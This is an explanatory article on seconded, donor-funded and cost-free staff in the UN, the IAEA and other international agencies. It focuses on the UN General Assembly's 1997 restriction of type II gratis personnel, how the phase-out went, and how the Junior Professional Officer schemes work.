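# Loaned, donor-funded and cost-free staff in international agencies

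## What makes a worker in an international agency a loaned one?

International agencies such as the United Nations (UN) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, pay their own staff largely out of dues from member states. They also use workers whom somebody else pays for, such as a military planner whom a defence ministry lends for a year, a young economist whose government finances her first UN post, or a nuclear engineer who costs the agency nothing. Some of these workers are on loan, which means that a government or another outside employer keeps them on its payroll, or holds their job open, while they work for the agency. Others are ordinary staff members whose salary comes from a donor. The two kinds are easy to confuse because UN statistics put many people of both kinds under one heading.

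### The international civil service

The few international organisations that existed before 1914 relied almost entirely on loaned staff. These were officials on secondment, posted temporarily from national administrations to which they would return. Maurice Hankey, secretary to the British war cabinet, wanted to staff the League of Nations in the same way when the Paris Peace Conference founded it in 1919. But he turned down the job of Secretary-General, which the former UN official John Burley calls "a very fortunate decision" in *The independence of the international civil service, 1919-2019*. The job went to the British diplomat Eric Drummond, who thought the League should have a staff of its own.

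The League's founding treaty gave Drummond almost no instructions beyond providing for a Secretary-General and "such secretaries and staff as may be required", as Karen Gram-Skjoldager notes in *From the League of Nations to the United Nations*. He started in a small London office with a staff of three. He settled on the principles of loyalty to the organisation ahead of one's own country, impartiality, and independence, which every official affirmed in an oath not to seek or receive instructions from any government. Arthur Balfour, the British member of the League's Council, reported in May 1920 that members of the secretariat became, for the time being, "the servants only of the League of Nations". According to Burley, the UN took over the wording of Drummond's oath in 1945.

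Burley, who co-wrote a book meant to restore Drummond's reputation, mostly describes the ideal. IO BIO's scholarly biography, *Drummond, Sir James Eric* (2016), covers much of the practice. Drummond quietly reserved most of the senior posts for nationals of the major states, and the more powerful the state, the more he deferred to its advice on whom to appoint. He expected these senior officials to stay in continuous contact with their home governments, but held the lower ranks to strict impartiality. High officials then recruited their compatriots, and national islands formed inside the secretariat. Drummond himself came from the British Foreign Office and returned to it in 1933 as ambassador to Italy. Still, some planners in 1919 had seriously considered leaving the League's secretarial work to national delegations. Compared with that, a joint staff working on the Secretary-General's instructions,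 eventually 700 people from around 40 countries, was a real departure.

The principle is now treaty law, set out in Articles 100 and 101 of the United Nations Charter (*Chapter XV*, on the Secretariat). Under Article 100, the Secretary-General and the staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other authority outside the organisation, and each member state undertakes not to try to influence them. Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints the staff, and the "paramount consideration" is efficiency, competence and integrity, with due regard to recruiting on as wide a geographical basis as possible.

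Article VII of the IAEA Statute closely matches these provisions but differs in some ways that matter for loans. IAEA staff may not take instructions from "any source external to the Agency" or disclose industrial secrets learned on duty. When recruiting, the Director General must consider members' contributions to the agency as well as geography. The agency must also keep its permanent staff "to a minimum", which leaves more of the work to people on limited terms. Articles 100 and 101 contain no such principle.

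### Dues, gifts and the posts they pay for

Member states finance an agency in two ways. One is through assessed contributions, the share of the regular budget that each member must pay. At the IAEA, the General Conference, where every member has a seat, draws up a scale for these contributions on the same principles as the UN's. The Board of Governors, which includes only some members, uses the scale to divide the agency's administrative expenses among all members.

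Voluntary contributions are anything extra that a government or another donor chooses to give. Under the IAEA Statute, they go into a general fund, which the Board spends with the General Conference's approval. Donors to international agencies often want more say in how their money is spent, so they earmark it, which means the agency must use it for a named purpose, such as a laboratory, a mine-clearance programme or the salary of one specialist.

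A staff post is extrabudgetary, or outside the regular budget, when the agency pays for it from voluntary contributions. Its holder may do similar work to a colleague on the regular budget and follow the same staff rules. The difference is that if the donor stops paying, the agency must find other money or close the post.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, separates these categories in its accounts. At the end of 2024, it had 734 posts, of which 587 were established and 147 extrabudgetary, so donors funded one post in five (ICAO, 2025). Another 70 people were gratis personnel, the UN's term for people whom a government or other entity provides and pays for. Unlike people in extrabudgetary posts, they held no post in the agency, and ICAO listed them as "non-staff" along with consultants and contractors.

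### Five questions

A scheme's name is a poor guide to how it works, because the same word can cover schemes with quite different terms. Five questions are a better guide.

1. Who selects the person? An agency can run its own competition, choose among a government's nominees, or accept whomever the government sends.
2. Who pays? A donor can send money to the agency, which then pays the person like anyone else on its payroll. A lender can also go on paying the person directly.
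3. Who instructs the person from day to day, and who appraises the work?
4. Who can end the posting? A lender with the right to recall someone can use it at any time, whereas a donor to a fixed-term post may have to wait until the contract comes up for renewal.
5. Where does the person work next? An official with a desk waiting in a ministry has a future superior outside the agency.

The table applies them to the main arrangements. The IAEA's cost-free experts, whom a state or institution supplies at no cost or partial cost to the agency, have two rows because their contracts differ so much. The last row is for seconded national experts, who are national officials on loan to the European Commission or another body of the European Union (EU).

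| Arrangement | Who selects? | Who pays? | Who instructs and appraises? | Who can end the posting? | Where next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career official | The agency | The agency, from the regular budget | The agency | The agency, under its staff rules | Usually the same agency |
| Holder of an extrabudgetary post | The agency | The agency, from voluntary contributions | The agency | The agency; the post may close if the money stops | Another post, or the open job market |
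| Junior Professional Officer (JPO) | The agency, often after screening for the donor | The donor government, through the agency | The agency | The agency; renewal also depends on donor funds | The open job market; some win staff posts |
| Type II loan to the UN | Governments nominate, the UN chooses | The lender, directly | The UN | Either side, on one month's notice | Usually the lender; no Secretariat post for six months |
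| IAEA cost-free expert, type A | The donor state selects, the Director General appoints | The donor state, through the IAEA | The IAEA | The IAEA; an extension needs the donor's agreement | Depends on whether an employer at home holds a job open |
| IAEA cost-free expert, type B | The donor | The donor, directly | The IAEA, under a special service agreement | Depends on that agreement | Usually the home employer |
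| EU seconded national expert | The home administration proposes, the EU body chooses | The home administration pays the salary, the EU body usually an allowance | The EU body | Either side | The home administration |

The third question hardly separates the rows, because on paper the agency directs everyone, and the ban on outside instructions extends to people on loan. Under the standards of conduct of the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU (2017), international civil servants are in no sense representatives of governments, and this "applies equally to those on secondment". The rows differ more in who pays the worker, who can end the posting and where the worker's next job comes from.

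### Donor-funded is not the same as loaned

A JPO and a type II loan have little in common inside the UN, though they look alike to the donor government, which in both cases pays for a person, usually one of its own nationals, to work there.

A junior professional officer (JPO) is a staff member of the agency. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) gives its JPOs fixed-term appointments under the UN Staff Regulations and Rules, usually for two to three years, and the partner countries cover all the costs. The United Nations handbook for new JPOs also refers them to the Staff Rules for their rights and obligations. Donors take part in choosing JPOs. Italy, for instance, has the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (DESA) assess and shortlist its candidates, but according to DESA's *Italian JPO Programme*, the UN body that will employ the person makes the final selection. A UN manager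 then directs the JPO's work. The United Nations' *JPO in Sustainable Development and Development Cooperation* (2026) describes one such post in the Secretary-General's office. The unit's deputy director supervises the JPO, and a second year depends on the office's priorities, the JPO's performance and the availability of funds. The funding condition gives the donor some influence over how long the job lasts, but not over what the JPO does.

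Type II loans are those made outside established schemes such as those for JPOs and interns. According to a United Nations press release (1997), the Secretary-General reported that gratis personnel remained, for the most part, staff of their own governments. Article 100 and the Staff Regulations therefore did not apply to them. The United Nations' *Gratis personnel* (1999), an administrative instruction with a model agreement attached, sets out the terms now in force for type II loans. Under that agreement, the people on loan "shall not be considered in any respect as being officials or staff". They have the legal status of experts on mission, which carries certain immunities. They must refuse instructions from any government about their UN work, and each signs an undertaking to do so. This duty resembles a staff member's, but it comes from the agreement with the lender and the signed undertaking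 rather than from the Charter.

The UN nevertheless counts both as gratis personnel. JPOs, also called associate experts, belong to type I, along with interns. The expert committee that advises the General Assembly on budgets reviewed the numbers in the United Nations' *Composition of the Secretariat* (2025). The Secretariat engaged 6,166 gratis personnel in 2022–2023, but 81.3 per cent of them were interns, so the total is far larger than the number of officials on loan. The committee also reported that 36.9 per cent of associate experts over the past ten years had moved "into staff roles". Since associate experts already held staff contracts, the phrase makes sense only if "staff" means people in the agency's own posts.

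The IAEA's cost-free expert scheme includes both loaned experts and experts who are not loaned. According to the agency's *Cost-free experts*, type A experts work under its staff rules. The agency pays their salaries, and the donor state reimburses it in full. Type B experts are not under those rules, and the donor pays them directly. Type C is for experts from developing countries with non-convertible currencies, and its cost is split. A type A expert resembles a more senior JPO, while a type B expert resembles someone on a UN type II loan.

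A staff contract does not prove that someone is not on loan, though. A civil servant can take leave from a ministry, sign an ordinary fixed-term contract with an agency, draw the agency's salary and still have a job to go back to. Such a person is on loan in the sense that matters for the fifth question, as Soviet officials in the UN Secretariat were for decades, even if the agency counts them as ordinary staff. Conversely, one government may pay the full cost of a post whose holder has no employer at home. Telling whether someone is on loan requires information about the job they left, which personnel statistics seldom include.

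### Why agencies accept them, and the usual worry

The most obvious reason to use loaned staff is speed. A new peacekeeping operation or tribunal needs people within weeks, while a budget takes months to pass. In the report behind the 1997 press release, the Secretary-General wrote that without gratis personnel the Secretariat could not have carried out recent mandates in time, particularly in military planning, disarmament, humanitarian assistance and the international tribunals. He also acknowledged that, as demands rose and budgets shrank, programme managers were accepting free staff to make up for posts they could no longer fund.

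Agencies also use loaned staff to get scarce expertise. An agency may need a specialist for a year or two but have no reason to keep one permanently, and the few qualified people may already work for governments. The IAEA offers its cost-free posts to people whose skills its own staff lack or its regular budget cannot cover. JPO posts are largely for training. *Junior Professional Officer Programme (JPO)*, from the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), presents the scheme as a way for donors to give professionals experience of international work, and the agency gains an extra worker.

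The usual worry is divided loyalty. If a ministry pays someone's salary and will decide on their next promotion, that person may give weight to what the ministry wants, or pass on what they learn, despite any undertaking they have signed. In March 1997 Conrad Mselle, who chaired the UN's advisory committee on budgets, raised a broader concern. He warned the General Assembly's budget committee that using free staff to get around budget difficulties "could distort the international character of the Organization and the equality of Member States". Six months later the Assembly restricted type II loans.

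## Why did the UN General Assembly restrict loaned staff in 1997, and did the limits hold?

The Assembly's own decisions had led to the staff loans it restricted. In the early 1990s the Assembly and the Security Council approved one new operation after another, while the Secretariat's authorised resources shrank. Fred Eckhard, a UN spokesman, said in the Group of 77's *G-77 seeks to phase out "gratis personnel" as soon as possible* that loans had spread with the sudden expansion of peacekeeping, when the Secretariat had too few people to handle 80,000 troops in 18 places. Governments sent experts to help, many of them serving military officers.

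The Assembly had also asked for loans directly. Three of its resolutions encouraged the Secretary-General to invite governments to fill peacekeeping support jobs free of charge, and a fourth suggested borrowing disaster relief experts. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the 50th Meeting* (1997) reports that a Dutch delegate listed these resolutions for the Fifth Committee, the Assembly's budget committee. But the UN had no common procedure for accepting loaned staff. The United Nations press release on the Secretary-General's report of November 1996 describes programme managers accepting people by various means, such as an exchange of letters with the government. In some cases the UN had no agreement with the individual. The Secretariat mostly accepted governments' nominees without checking their qualifications or experience.

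On 31 October 1996 the Secretariat had 442 people on type II loans. The peacekeeping department had 141 of them, all military officers, with 124 in the department itself and 17 in the field. Another 112, from 16 countries, worked for the UN Special Commission, which oversaw the elimination of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda had 87 between them, and the humanitarian department had about 65. The rest worked in areas such as economic research, internal oversight and procurement. Developed countries supplied 80 per cent of loaned staff. Donors had set up a trust fund to sponsor officers from developing countries, but by then it had paid for only four people.

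### What "free" officers cost

The lending governments paid the salaries, but the UN still had to provide offices, telephones, secretaries and medical services. The Secretary-General calculated the cost of the 124 officers in the peacekeeping department, whose governments paid them about $12.5 million a year in total, or roughly $100,000 each.

| What the UN paid for | Cost for 124 officers | Running total as a share of salaries |
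|---|---|---|
| Recurring support, at $17,900 per officer | $2.2 million | 18 per cent |
| Travel and daily allowances | $0.25 million | 20 per cent |
| One-time set-up, at $12,800 per officer | $1.6 million | 33 per cent |

The UN's costs as a percentage of the officers' salaries depend on how long the officers stay, because furniture, wiring and computers are one-time costs. The figure of 33 per cent applies to a year in which all 124 officers arrive at once. If each stayed for two years, it would be about 26 per cent. For officers who already have a desk, it is about 20 per cent.

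Even in the most expensive case, the UN spent about $4 million on officers whose salaries came to $12.5 million, a good bargain for the organisation as a whole. But the $4 million came from budgets that all member states pay into, while only a handful of governments had made the offers that committed the money. UN financial rules required the Secretary-General to get the consent of the appropriate authority before accepting any gift that created extra costs. The Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ) found that he had not fully complied.

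The Secretariat tried to recover its costs by charging lenders 13 per cent, plus 1 per cent where applicable to cover compensation for injury, illness or death. The Assembly had adopted the 13 per cent rate in 1980 for services that donors financed outside the regular budget. Charging that rate on the 124 officers' salaries would have raised about $1.6 million, less than the $2.2 million in recurring costs. The Secretary-General concluded that the charge was not excessive.

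Most governments paid the charge, but some refused, and the Secretariat sometimes waived it. The United States thought it unrealistic to bill a country for a service that the UN had requested and the country was already paying for. It also argued that the charge had no proper legal basis for type II loans. The European Union (EU) wanted to keep the charge for extra activities that donors chose to support, but drop it where loaned staff did work that the Assembly had ordered. Cuba defended the charge, arguing that lenders also benefited because their staff received training and came home with first-hand knowledge of the UN.

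In April 1997 the Assembly asked for a study and left the overhead charge unchanged in the meantime, according to a United Nations (1997) addendum to the Secretary-General's report. A year later, in the United Nations' *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1998), the Secretary-General accepted the lenders' view and argued that the charge should not apply to loans that met the Assembly's new conditions. He reasoned that a loaned specialist would fill a post already in the budget, so the UN would have had to pay the overheads anyway. Someone lent for a new mandate would stay only briefly, until the Assembly approved a post. This reasoning holds as long as loans stay within those conditions. If a department takes on more people than its budget provides for, all members are again paying the overheads for staff lent by a few governments.

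### The debate of March 1997

The Fifth Committee considered two reports on 11 and 12 March. In the first, the Secretary-General proposed 11 guidelines for loans. He wanted to accept loaned staff only exceptionally, and to keep them out of supervision, policy and confidential work. The second report came from ACABQ, which wanted every budget to show all the staff a unit needed, whoever paid for them. ACABQ would have allowed type II loans only for urgent needs, such as the start of an operation, and for very specialised functions. It also suggested that the Assembly might limit the share of loaned staff in any one unit.

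Daudi Mwakawago of Tanzania spoke for China and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries. He objected to a system in which a country could lend someone only if it could afford to keep that person in New York, though he did not question the integrity of the people on loan or the motives of their governments. The Group had 132 members, but they filled only one of the 63 loaned positions at the tribunals and 32 of the 125 in the peacekeeping department. Mwakawago found it ironic that countries which had sent thousands of troops on UN missions apparently could not produce a military planner.

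He also complained that some loaned staff who were not fully accountable to the Secretary-General ran Secretariat units or represented him in talks with governments. Others had won UN jobs, sometimes by bypassing normal recruitment, while the organisation was making its own staff redundant. Some of the countries pressing hardest for budget cuts saw little wrong with using loaned staff to fill the gaps. The Group wanted every use of loaned staff to require the Assembly's approval.

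Ahmad Kamal of Pakistan concentrated on the peacekeeping department, where 125 of 143 military personnel were on loan. He said the UN had "subcontracted" the responsibilities of some departments to a handful of member states. By his count, all 56 personnel in the division for field administration and logistics were on loan, and he asked what specialist skill that work required.

Later figures suggest he had a point. In September 1998 the department still had 100 people on loan, and the United Nations' *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1998) lists their jobs. Many required military or technical experience in areas such as demining, air safety and sealift, but others were for nine finance officers handling claims, two chief clerks, a finance clerk and an administrative assistant. The chief of the mission planning service was also on loan, so a lender's employee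 ran a central part of the department's work.

Cuba made the most serious accusation, that some states were using loans to infiltrate the Secretariat, influence its decisions and obtain sensitive information. As proof, its delegate cited the Secretary-General's own report. According to the report, when the Secretariat asked lending governments to propose candidates for vacant posts, some replied that they would rather lend people. This is consistent with Cuba's accusation, but a government might also prefer a loan because it does not want to lose a good officer permanently. The summary of Cuba's speech does not name anyone who had leaked information or acted on a government's orders.

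The US delegate, Karl Inderfurth, counted it as a benefit that loaned staff took what they had learned about the UN back to their governments. His main argument was that the Secretariat would never have filled the jobs in time through normal recruitment, which could have put missions in jeopardy. He also said some of the work needed the knowledge of officers still on active service. He conceded that regular staff could do some of the loaned staff's jobs, and that international civil servants should not report to people on loan.

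The United States was also concerned about cost. ACABQ wanted to budget for the jobs that loaned staff were doing, and Inderfurth feared that this would end loans and push the regular budget over its ceiling. According to a press account of the meeting (United Nations, 1997), he cited an ACABQ figure of $40 million as the cost to the UN of some 450 loans. That would be about $89,000 per person, which is five times the recurring cost of supporting a loaned officer but close to an officer's salary, so the $40 million was probably the value of the loans rather than what the UN spent on them.

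The EU argued that the total of 442 was not alarming given where the people worked. It said almost all of them were there because of special circumstances or at the Assembly's request, and that the tribunals' prosecutors could not have achieved their results without loaned investigators and lawyers. The EU therefore opposed a limit per unit. It thought bodies such as the Iraq commission, which depended largely on staff paid for outside the regular budget, should be free to continue doing so.

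Opinion did not divide neatly between rich and poor countries. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, warned against making staff loans a permanent practice or using them to fill posts left vacant to save money. Singapore shared the Group of 77's worries about fairness and accountability, but pointed out that restricting loans would not ease the UN's shortage of money. Its delegate, Ho Tong Yen, would accept loaned staff in senior positions if they were accountable to the UN and every member state could offer candidates. He supported the 13 per cent charge and advised against ending loans abruptly.

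Of all these proposals, ACABQ's cap per unit would have dealt most directly with dependence on lenders. A ban on outside instructions governs how loaned officers behave, but doesn't help a unit that would stop working if they left. Even in September 1998, after a year of reductions, the peacekeeping department had 34 people on loan for every 100 regular staff, compared with fewer than three in the other departments that used type II loans. A cap of, say, one loan for every ten staff would have forced a decision about peacekeeping without affecting those departments. It would also have crippled the Iraq commission unless the Assembly had exempted it.

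### What the Assembly decided

The Group of 77 withdrew a draft of its own, and the Fifth Committee approved a compromise on the evening of 12 September 1997. The Assembly adopted it three days later, without a vote, as resolution 51/243. Its provisions appear in the official summary, the United Nations' *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997), and in the Secretary-General's plan for carrying them out, the United Nations' *Phasing out the use of gratis personnel in the Secretariat* (1997):

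- **Money (paragraphs 1 to 3).** Loaned staff are no substitute for staff recruited to authorised posts. Members must finance the work they approve in the manner the Assembly decides, and the UN should not seek loans for financial reasons.
- **Permitted uses (paragraph 4).** The Secretary-General may accept type II loans in two cases only. The first, under 4(a), is to provide expertise that the organisation lacks, for "very specialized functions" that he identifies, after the approval of a budget and for a limited period. The second, under 4(b), is to give temporary and urgent help with a new or expanded mandate until the Assembly decides on its resources.
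- **Reporting (paragraphs 6 and 12).** Every quarter the Secretary-General must report, through ACABQ, on the loans he has accepted. Once a year he must also list the nationality, length of service and functions of all gratis personnel.
- **Existing loans (paragraphs 9 and 13).** He must phase out "expeditiously" all type II loans that fall outside the two permitted uses, and report on the effects.
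- **Conduct and selection.** He must revise his guidelines so that loaned staff meet the standards of Articles 100 and 101 and have the same obligations as regular staff. Selection must be open and geographically wide, and he must tell all member states when the UN needs someone.

The 1997 restrictions gave the Group of 77 a ban on using staff loans to save money, but not the power it had wanted over each case. The Secretary-General would decide which functions were specialised enough for loaned staff and report afterwards. Lenders could still legally lend staff, and the official summary lists no cap on the number per unit.

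The members also disagreed about who would pay. According to a United Nations (1997) press account of the committee's last meeting, the United States joined the consensus on the understanding that the resolution would not increase the UN's resources or raise assessments under the 1998–1999 regular budget. But for the work to continue, someone would have to pay the loaned staff's replacements. Japan's delegate supported the text and remarked on the distance between "the right direction and reality".

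### How the phase-out went

As of 1 November 1997, the Secretary-General counted 204 type II loans, including 130 in peacekeeping and 59 at the tribunals. He proposed replacing the tribunals' loaned staff with people in temporary posts by the end of June 1998. Replacing those in peacekeeping would take until 31 December 1999. He warned that withdrawing loaned officers at once would "seriously jeopardize" the peacekeeping department, because many were doing work the Assembly had ordered.

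The Group of 77 found this too slow. In June 1998 it called for an end to loans as soon as possible, and one delegate complained that the Secretariat kept giving different totals. The Fifth Committee agreed that the UN should finish recruiting replacements by February 1999. In October the Assembly's resolution 53/11, *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1998), recorded the Secretary-General's assurance that he would finish by 28 February, ten months earlier than he had planned.

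The Assembly was not satisfied with how the Secretary-General had applied the rules in the meantime. It noted that he had failed to show that all the loaned officers in peacekeeping had very specialised skills unavailable inside the UN. The tribunals had taken on more loaned staff because they could not recruit fast enough, which was not a valid reason under the 1997 resolution. The Secretariat had also treated some member states differently from others when it extended the deadline for applications to the replacement posts.

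The numbers support the Assembly's criticism. The Secretary-General's plan listed when each loan agreement would end. If the UN had let them all expire on schedule, 43 of the 204 loaned staff would have remained at the end of September 1998, but 134 people were on loan. The peacekeeping department would have had 39 but had 100. The UN had therefore extended many loans or accepted replacements.

Some of the new loans fitted the rules well. Between July and September 1998 the UN accepted 23 people. Six were senior political figures whom the Secretary-General sent to Algeria for a few weeks at its government's invitation. It is hard to see how permanent staff could have done that. Eight were investigators for the Rwanda tribunal, and eight were military officers for the peacekeeping department. Two of the officers came as duty officers, a job that ten loaned officers were doing in the department's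 situation centre that September. One British liaison officer's agreement ran to the end of 1999, well past the new deadline.

During the phase-out, headquarters also learned of staff loans it had not been counting. In November 1998 the UN office in Nairobi reported several for the first time, including one that had begun in October 1993. Some were due to run beyond February 1999, and the head of the office was told to end the loans at the UN's human settlements centre by then.

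Some people stayed at the UN after their loans ended. Another resolution of 1997 barred people on unpaid loans from taking Secretariat posts until six months after they left. The Yugoslavia tribunal asked for exceptions because its loaned investigators and lawyers knew the cases in detail, and the number of detainees had suddenly risen. The Secretary-General approved 17 exceptions, one of them apparently for the Rwanda tribunal. By November 1998, 12 of the 17 had accepted jobs, three had declined, one offer was pending and one had been withdrawn. The candidates had to compete for the posts, but their main advantage came from having worked there on loan. The Group of 77 had complained about something close to this in 1997. These figures exclude any loaned officers hired by the peacekeeping department.

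### How much of the fall was real?

Official totals fell from 442 in October 1996 to 134 two years later. Part of the drop came from the Secretariat changing what it counted as type II.

| Where people on loan worked | 31 October 1996 | 30 September 1997 | 30 September 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacekeeping department | 141 | 133 | 100 |
| The two tribunals | 87 | 60 | 26 |
| Humanitarian office | 64 | 84 | 2 |
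| Other offices | 38 | 18 | 6 |
| Iraq commission | 112 | 109, under type I | 18, under type I |
| Reported as type II | 442 | 295 | 134 |
| Total with the Iraq commission added back | 442 | 404 | 152 |

The first big difference came from the Iraq commission, whose inspectors were among the 442 but were listed in later reports under type I, alongside interns and junior staff. The UN manual page *Gratis personnel type II* still excludes people serving under a scheme that the Secretary-General reported to the Security Council in April 1991, which appears to be the commission's. There was a case for treating the inspectors separately, since governments had staffed the commission with loaned experts from the start. The number of staff on loan to the commission fell sharply by 1998, but not because resolution 51/243 required it.

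The second difference was in how humanitarian loans were counted. The Secretary-General announced that people doing purely technical and operational work for the humanitarian office would count as type I from then on. His total of 204 also left out 80 members of a disaster assessment team, whom the office called on only when needed. Although it makes sense to treat people on standby differently from an officer who works at headquarters all year, the 80 do not seem to have been counted under type I either, where the number of technical cooperation experts went from 32 to 31.

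The number of loans fell by about 11 per cent between October 1996 and November 1997, from 442 to about 393. A lower count of 204 for November 1997, which would mean a fall of more than half, leaves out the disaster team and the Iraq commission. The larger reductions came in the following year. Excluding the humanitarian office and the Iraq commission, the number of loans fell by 37 per cent between September 1997 and September 1998, from 211 to 132. The tribunals accounted for 34 of the 79 loans that ended, and peacekeeping for 33.

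After the phase-out began, most loaned staff still came from developed countries. These countries supplied about 86 per cent of the 134 people still on loan in September 1998, at least as high a share as before the resolution. The United States had lent the most, 19, followed by the United Kingdom with 11. Although the Assembly had wanted loans to be temporary, 41 per cent of the 134 had been on loan for more than two years.

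### What peacekeeping gained and lost

Ending the loans meant that peacekeeping needed a larger budget. According to a United Nations (1998) press release, the Secretary-General requested 469 temporary headquarters posts for the year from July 1998, up from 346. Of the additional posts, 106 were to replace people on loan. The total request was almost $7 million higher than the previous year's, even though it assumed that the new posts would be vacant half the time.

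The department stood to gain control over these posts. It could choose who filled them, those people would be bound by the UN's staff rules, and no single government could take a post away by calling someone home. Candidates from countries that could not afford to lend an officer could now apply. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to recruit for the posts on as wide a geographical basis as possible.

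The UN probably lost speed and up-to-date military knowledge, as the United States had warned. The assumption that half the new posts would be empty suggests that the Secretariat also expected recruitment to be slow. But budget papers are poor evidence of how well missions were planned before and after the change, so they cannot show whether the loaned officers did the job better.

The UN still borrows serving government experts for peacekeeping. They come under a separate category, "government provided personnel", which only peacekeeping operations and special political missions may use. According to the manual page *Consultants and Individual Contractors*, they fill specialised jobs for which the expertise is generally found only in government service. This is close to Pakistan's 1997 proposal to confine loans to the field.

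### Loans since 1999

The administrative instruction of May 1999 set working rules for the two permitted uses. Loans for very specialised functions can last up to a year, and loans for new mandates normally last six months. The Assembly had allowed loans for expertise "not available" within the organisation, while the manual uses a slightly looser test, "not readily available". In 1997 the Assembly asked for quarterly and annual reports, but in a later resolution, 57/281 B, *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities*, it asked for the information only every two years.

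The Secretariat used 355 people on type II loans in 2022–2023, almost three times the total of about 121 in the previous two years, according to ACABQ's report of January 2025. The United Nations attributes the rise mainly to demand for skills its own staff lacked, such as training people to use heavy equipment or deal with improvised bombs. Apart from interns, the other gratis personnel were 684 associate experts and 116 technical cooperation experts.

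The new total is not comparable with the similar figure of 442 for 1996. The older figure counts everyone on loan on a single day, while the newer one counts everyone who served at any time over two years, so a trainer who came for a few weeks counts the same as an officer who stayed throughout. The Secretariat had 36,757 staff at the end of 2023, so people on type II loans made up a very small part of its workforce. Individual units could still rely heavily on them, and a cap per unit would have addressed that problem.

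The 355 loaned staff had 86 nationalities, up from 45 in 2014–2015, and about 55 per cent came from developed countries. Japan had the most with 27, followed by the Democratic Republic of the Congo with 26, Germany with 22, Switzerland with 19 and Sweden with 18. The United States, which had defended loans in 1997 and supplied more staff than any other country in 1998, had three.

However, the nationality of loaned staff no longer reliably shows who lent them. Japan, Norway, Canada and Australia were the largest contributors of type II staff and technical cooperation experts, together providing a third of them, yet only four Norwegians served in the two categories combined. Norway must therefore have supplied people of other nationalities, and the range of nationalities overstates the range of lenders. Even so, the number of countries and organisations providing such staff had grown from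 19 to 57 in two years.

ACABQ has become more accepting of loaned staff. In 1997 it suggested limiting their share of each unit, but in 2025 it welcomed the growing number of donors and called for more. It still told the Secretariat that better planning should reduce the need for non-staff workers in general. The Secretariat said it was reviewing its policies on gratis personnel but did not say whether it meant to tighten or relax them.

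The limits held best against the practice that had caused the most anger in 1997, using free officers to run a headquarters department that members would not pay for. They held less well when the Secretary-General said the UN lacked a particular skill, because he decided whether that was true and the Assembly saw the figures only afterwards. The recent growth in free staff has come through this exception.

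## Who enters the UN system through junior posts paid for by donor governments?

The General Assembly's 1997 restrictions did not affect Junior Professional Officers (JPOs), whom some agencies call associate professional officers. The resolution dealt only with type II personnel, and JPOs are type I, a category the Group of 77 accepted. Posta and Terzi (2008), in *Junior Professional Officer/Associate Expert/Associate Professional Officer Programmes in United Nations System Organizations*, trace the JPO schemes to 1954, when the Netherlands offered young graduates to the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) free of charge.

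Many junior professional officers (JPOs) stay in the UN system after the donor stops paying. By 2008, one in three resident coordinators, who lead the UN's work in individual countries, had started as a JPO.

### From job description to final payment

In 2026 Germany's JPO programme included a post in the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in New York. The post lasts two years, with a possible third, and candidates need two years' work experience, according to the United Nations' job description, *JPO in Programme Management (Digital Cooperation & Technology)*. The office belongs to the UN Secretariat, and UN DESA's *UN JPO Programme* (2024) describes the Secretariat's procedure.

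An agreement between the donor government and the UN sets the legal and financial terms for all the JPOs the country will sponsor. An office that wants a JPO then writes a job description, which the UN's JPO team reviews and adds to a catalogue for donors. A government can reserve a post outright or earmark it for a limited time while it decides. If no government wants the post, it stays empty. UNDP deletes requests that have gone two years without a sponsor.

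The donor advertises the post at home. Germany does this through its federal employment agency, the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, on its *JPO-Programm* page. The donor reviews the applications and sends the UN a shortlist. The JPO team checks that the candidates are eligible, and the office that will employ the JPO interviews them, alone or with the donor. The office ranks the candidates it would accept, and the donor confirms that the chosen one is available. The process takes at least six months from when the post is advertised.

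Donors differ in how much of the selection they control. UNDP's *Junior Professional Officer Programme* (2025) sets out three routes, in which UNDP runs the whole recruitment, shares it with the donor, or makes only the final selection. JPOs recruited by either of the first two routes count as internal candidates for later UNDP vacancies, while those recruited by the donor count as external candidates. A government that wants its JPOs to stay at UNDP therefore has a reason to give up some control over choosing them.

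In Italy's programme, the foreign ministry decides which posts to fund, according to UN DESA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. UN DESA's *Selection process* explains that UN experts choose up to eight candidates per post for interview. For one post in the 2024 round, UN DESA announced that candidates would first have an extra interview with a panel from the Italian and French foreign ministries, partly on recent relations between the two countries. That knowledge is more obviously useful to the ministries than to an international agency.

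A two-year posting costs the donor $320,000 to $450,000 on average, depending on the location and the JPO's family. Agencies normally add 12 per cent for administration, and UNDP charges 14 or 15 per cent when it runs the whole recruitment. The office provides a desk, a computer and a supervisor.

UNDP appoints JPOs for one year at a time. To renew a contract, it needs the agreement of the JPO, the head of the office and the donor. It sends the donor an evaluation of the JPO's work with the request, so the donor learns how its candidate is performing before deciding whether to keep paying.

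Some donors pay for a third year in full, while others split the cost equally with UNDP. UNDP can also keep a JPO in the same job at its own expense for up to 12 months, but any jointly funded extension counts towards that limit. To keep the person longer, it must create a new post and hold a competition. JPOs can apply for regular UNDP posts after 15 months, but UNDP cannot simply move them into one.

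A few JPOs may be on loan as well as donor-funded. UNDP considers requests from JPOs to stay on unpaid leave from a government job, if the donor's agreement allows it. Those who win a regular UNDP post must resign from the government before taking it up.

### Who the JPOs were in 2008

Posta and Terzi were inspectors at the Joint Inspection Unit (JIU), which reviews how organisations across the UN system work. Between February and July 2008 they sent questionnaires to 12 organisations with large Junior Professional Officer (JPO) programmes and interviewed managers, supervisors and randomly selected JPOs. They also asked ten donor governments for their views and drew on evaluations by five donors.

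Nearly everyone Posta and Terzi spoke to benefited from the schemes, and nearly all were satisfied. Posta and Terzi found no evaluation of what JPOs as a whole had contributed to the agencies' programmes, so their review is much better evidence of who the JPOs were than of how much good the JPOs did.

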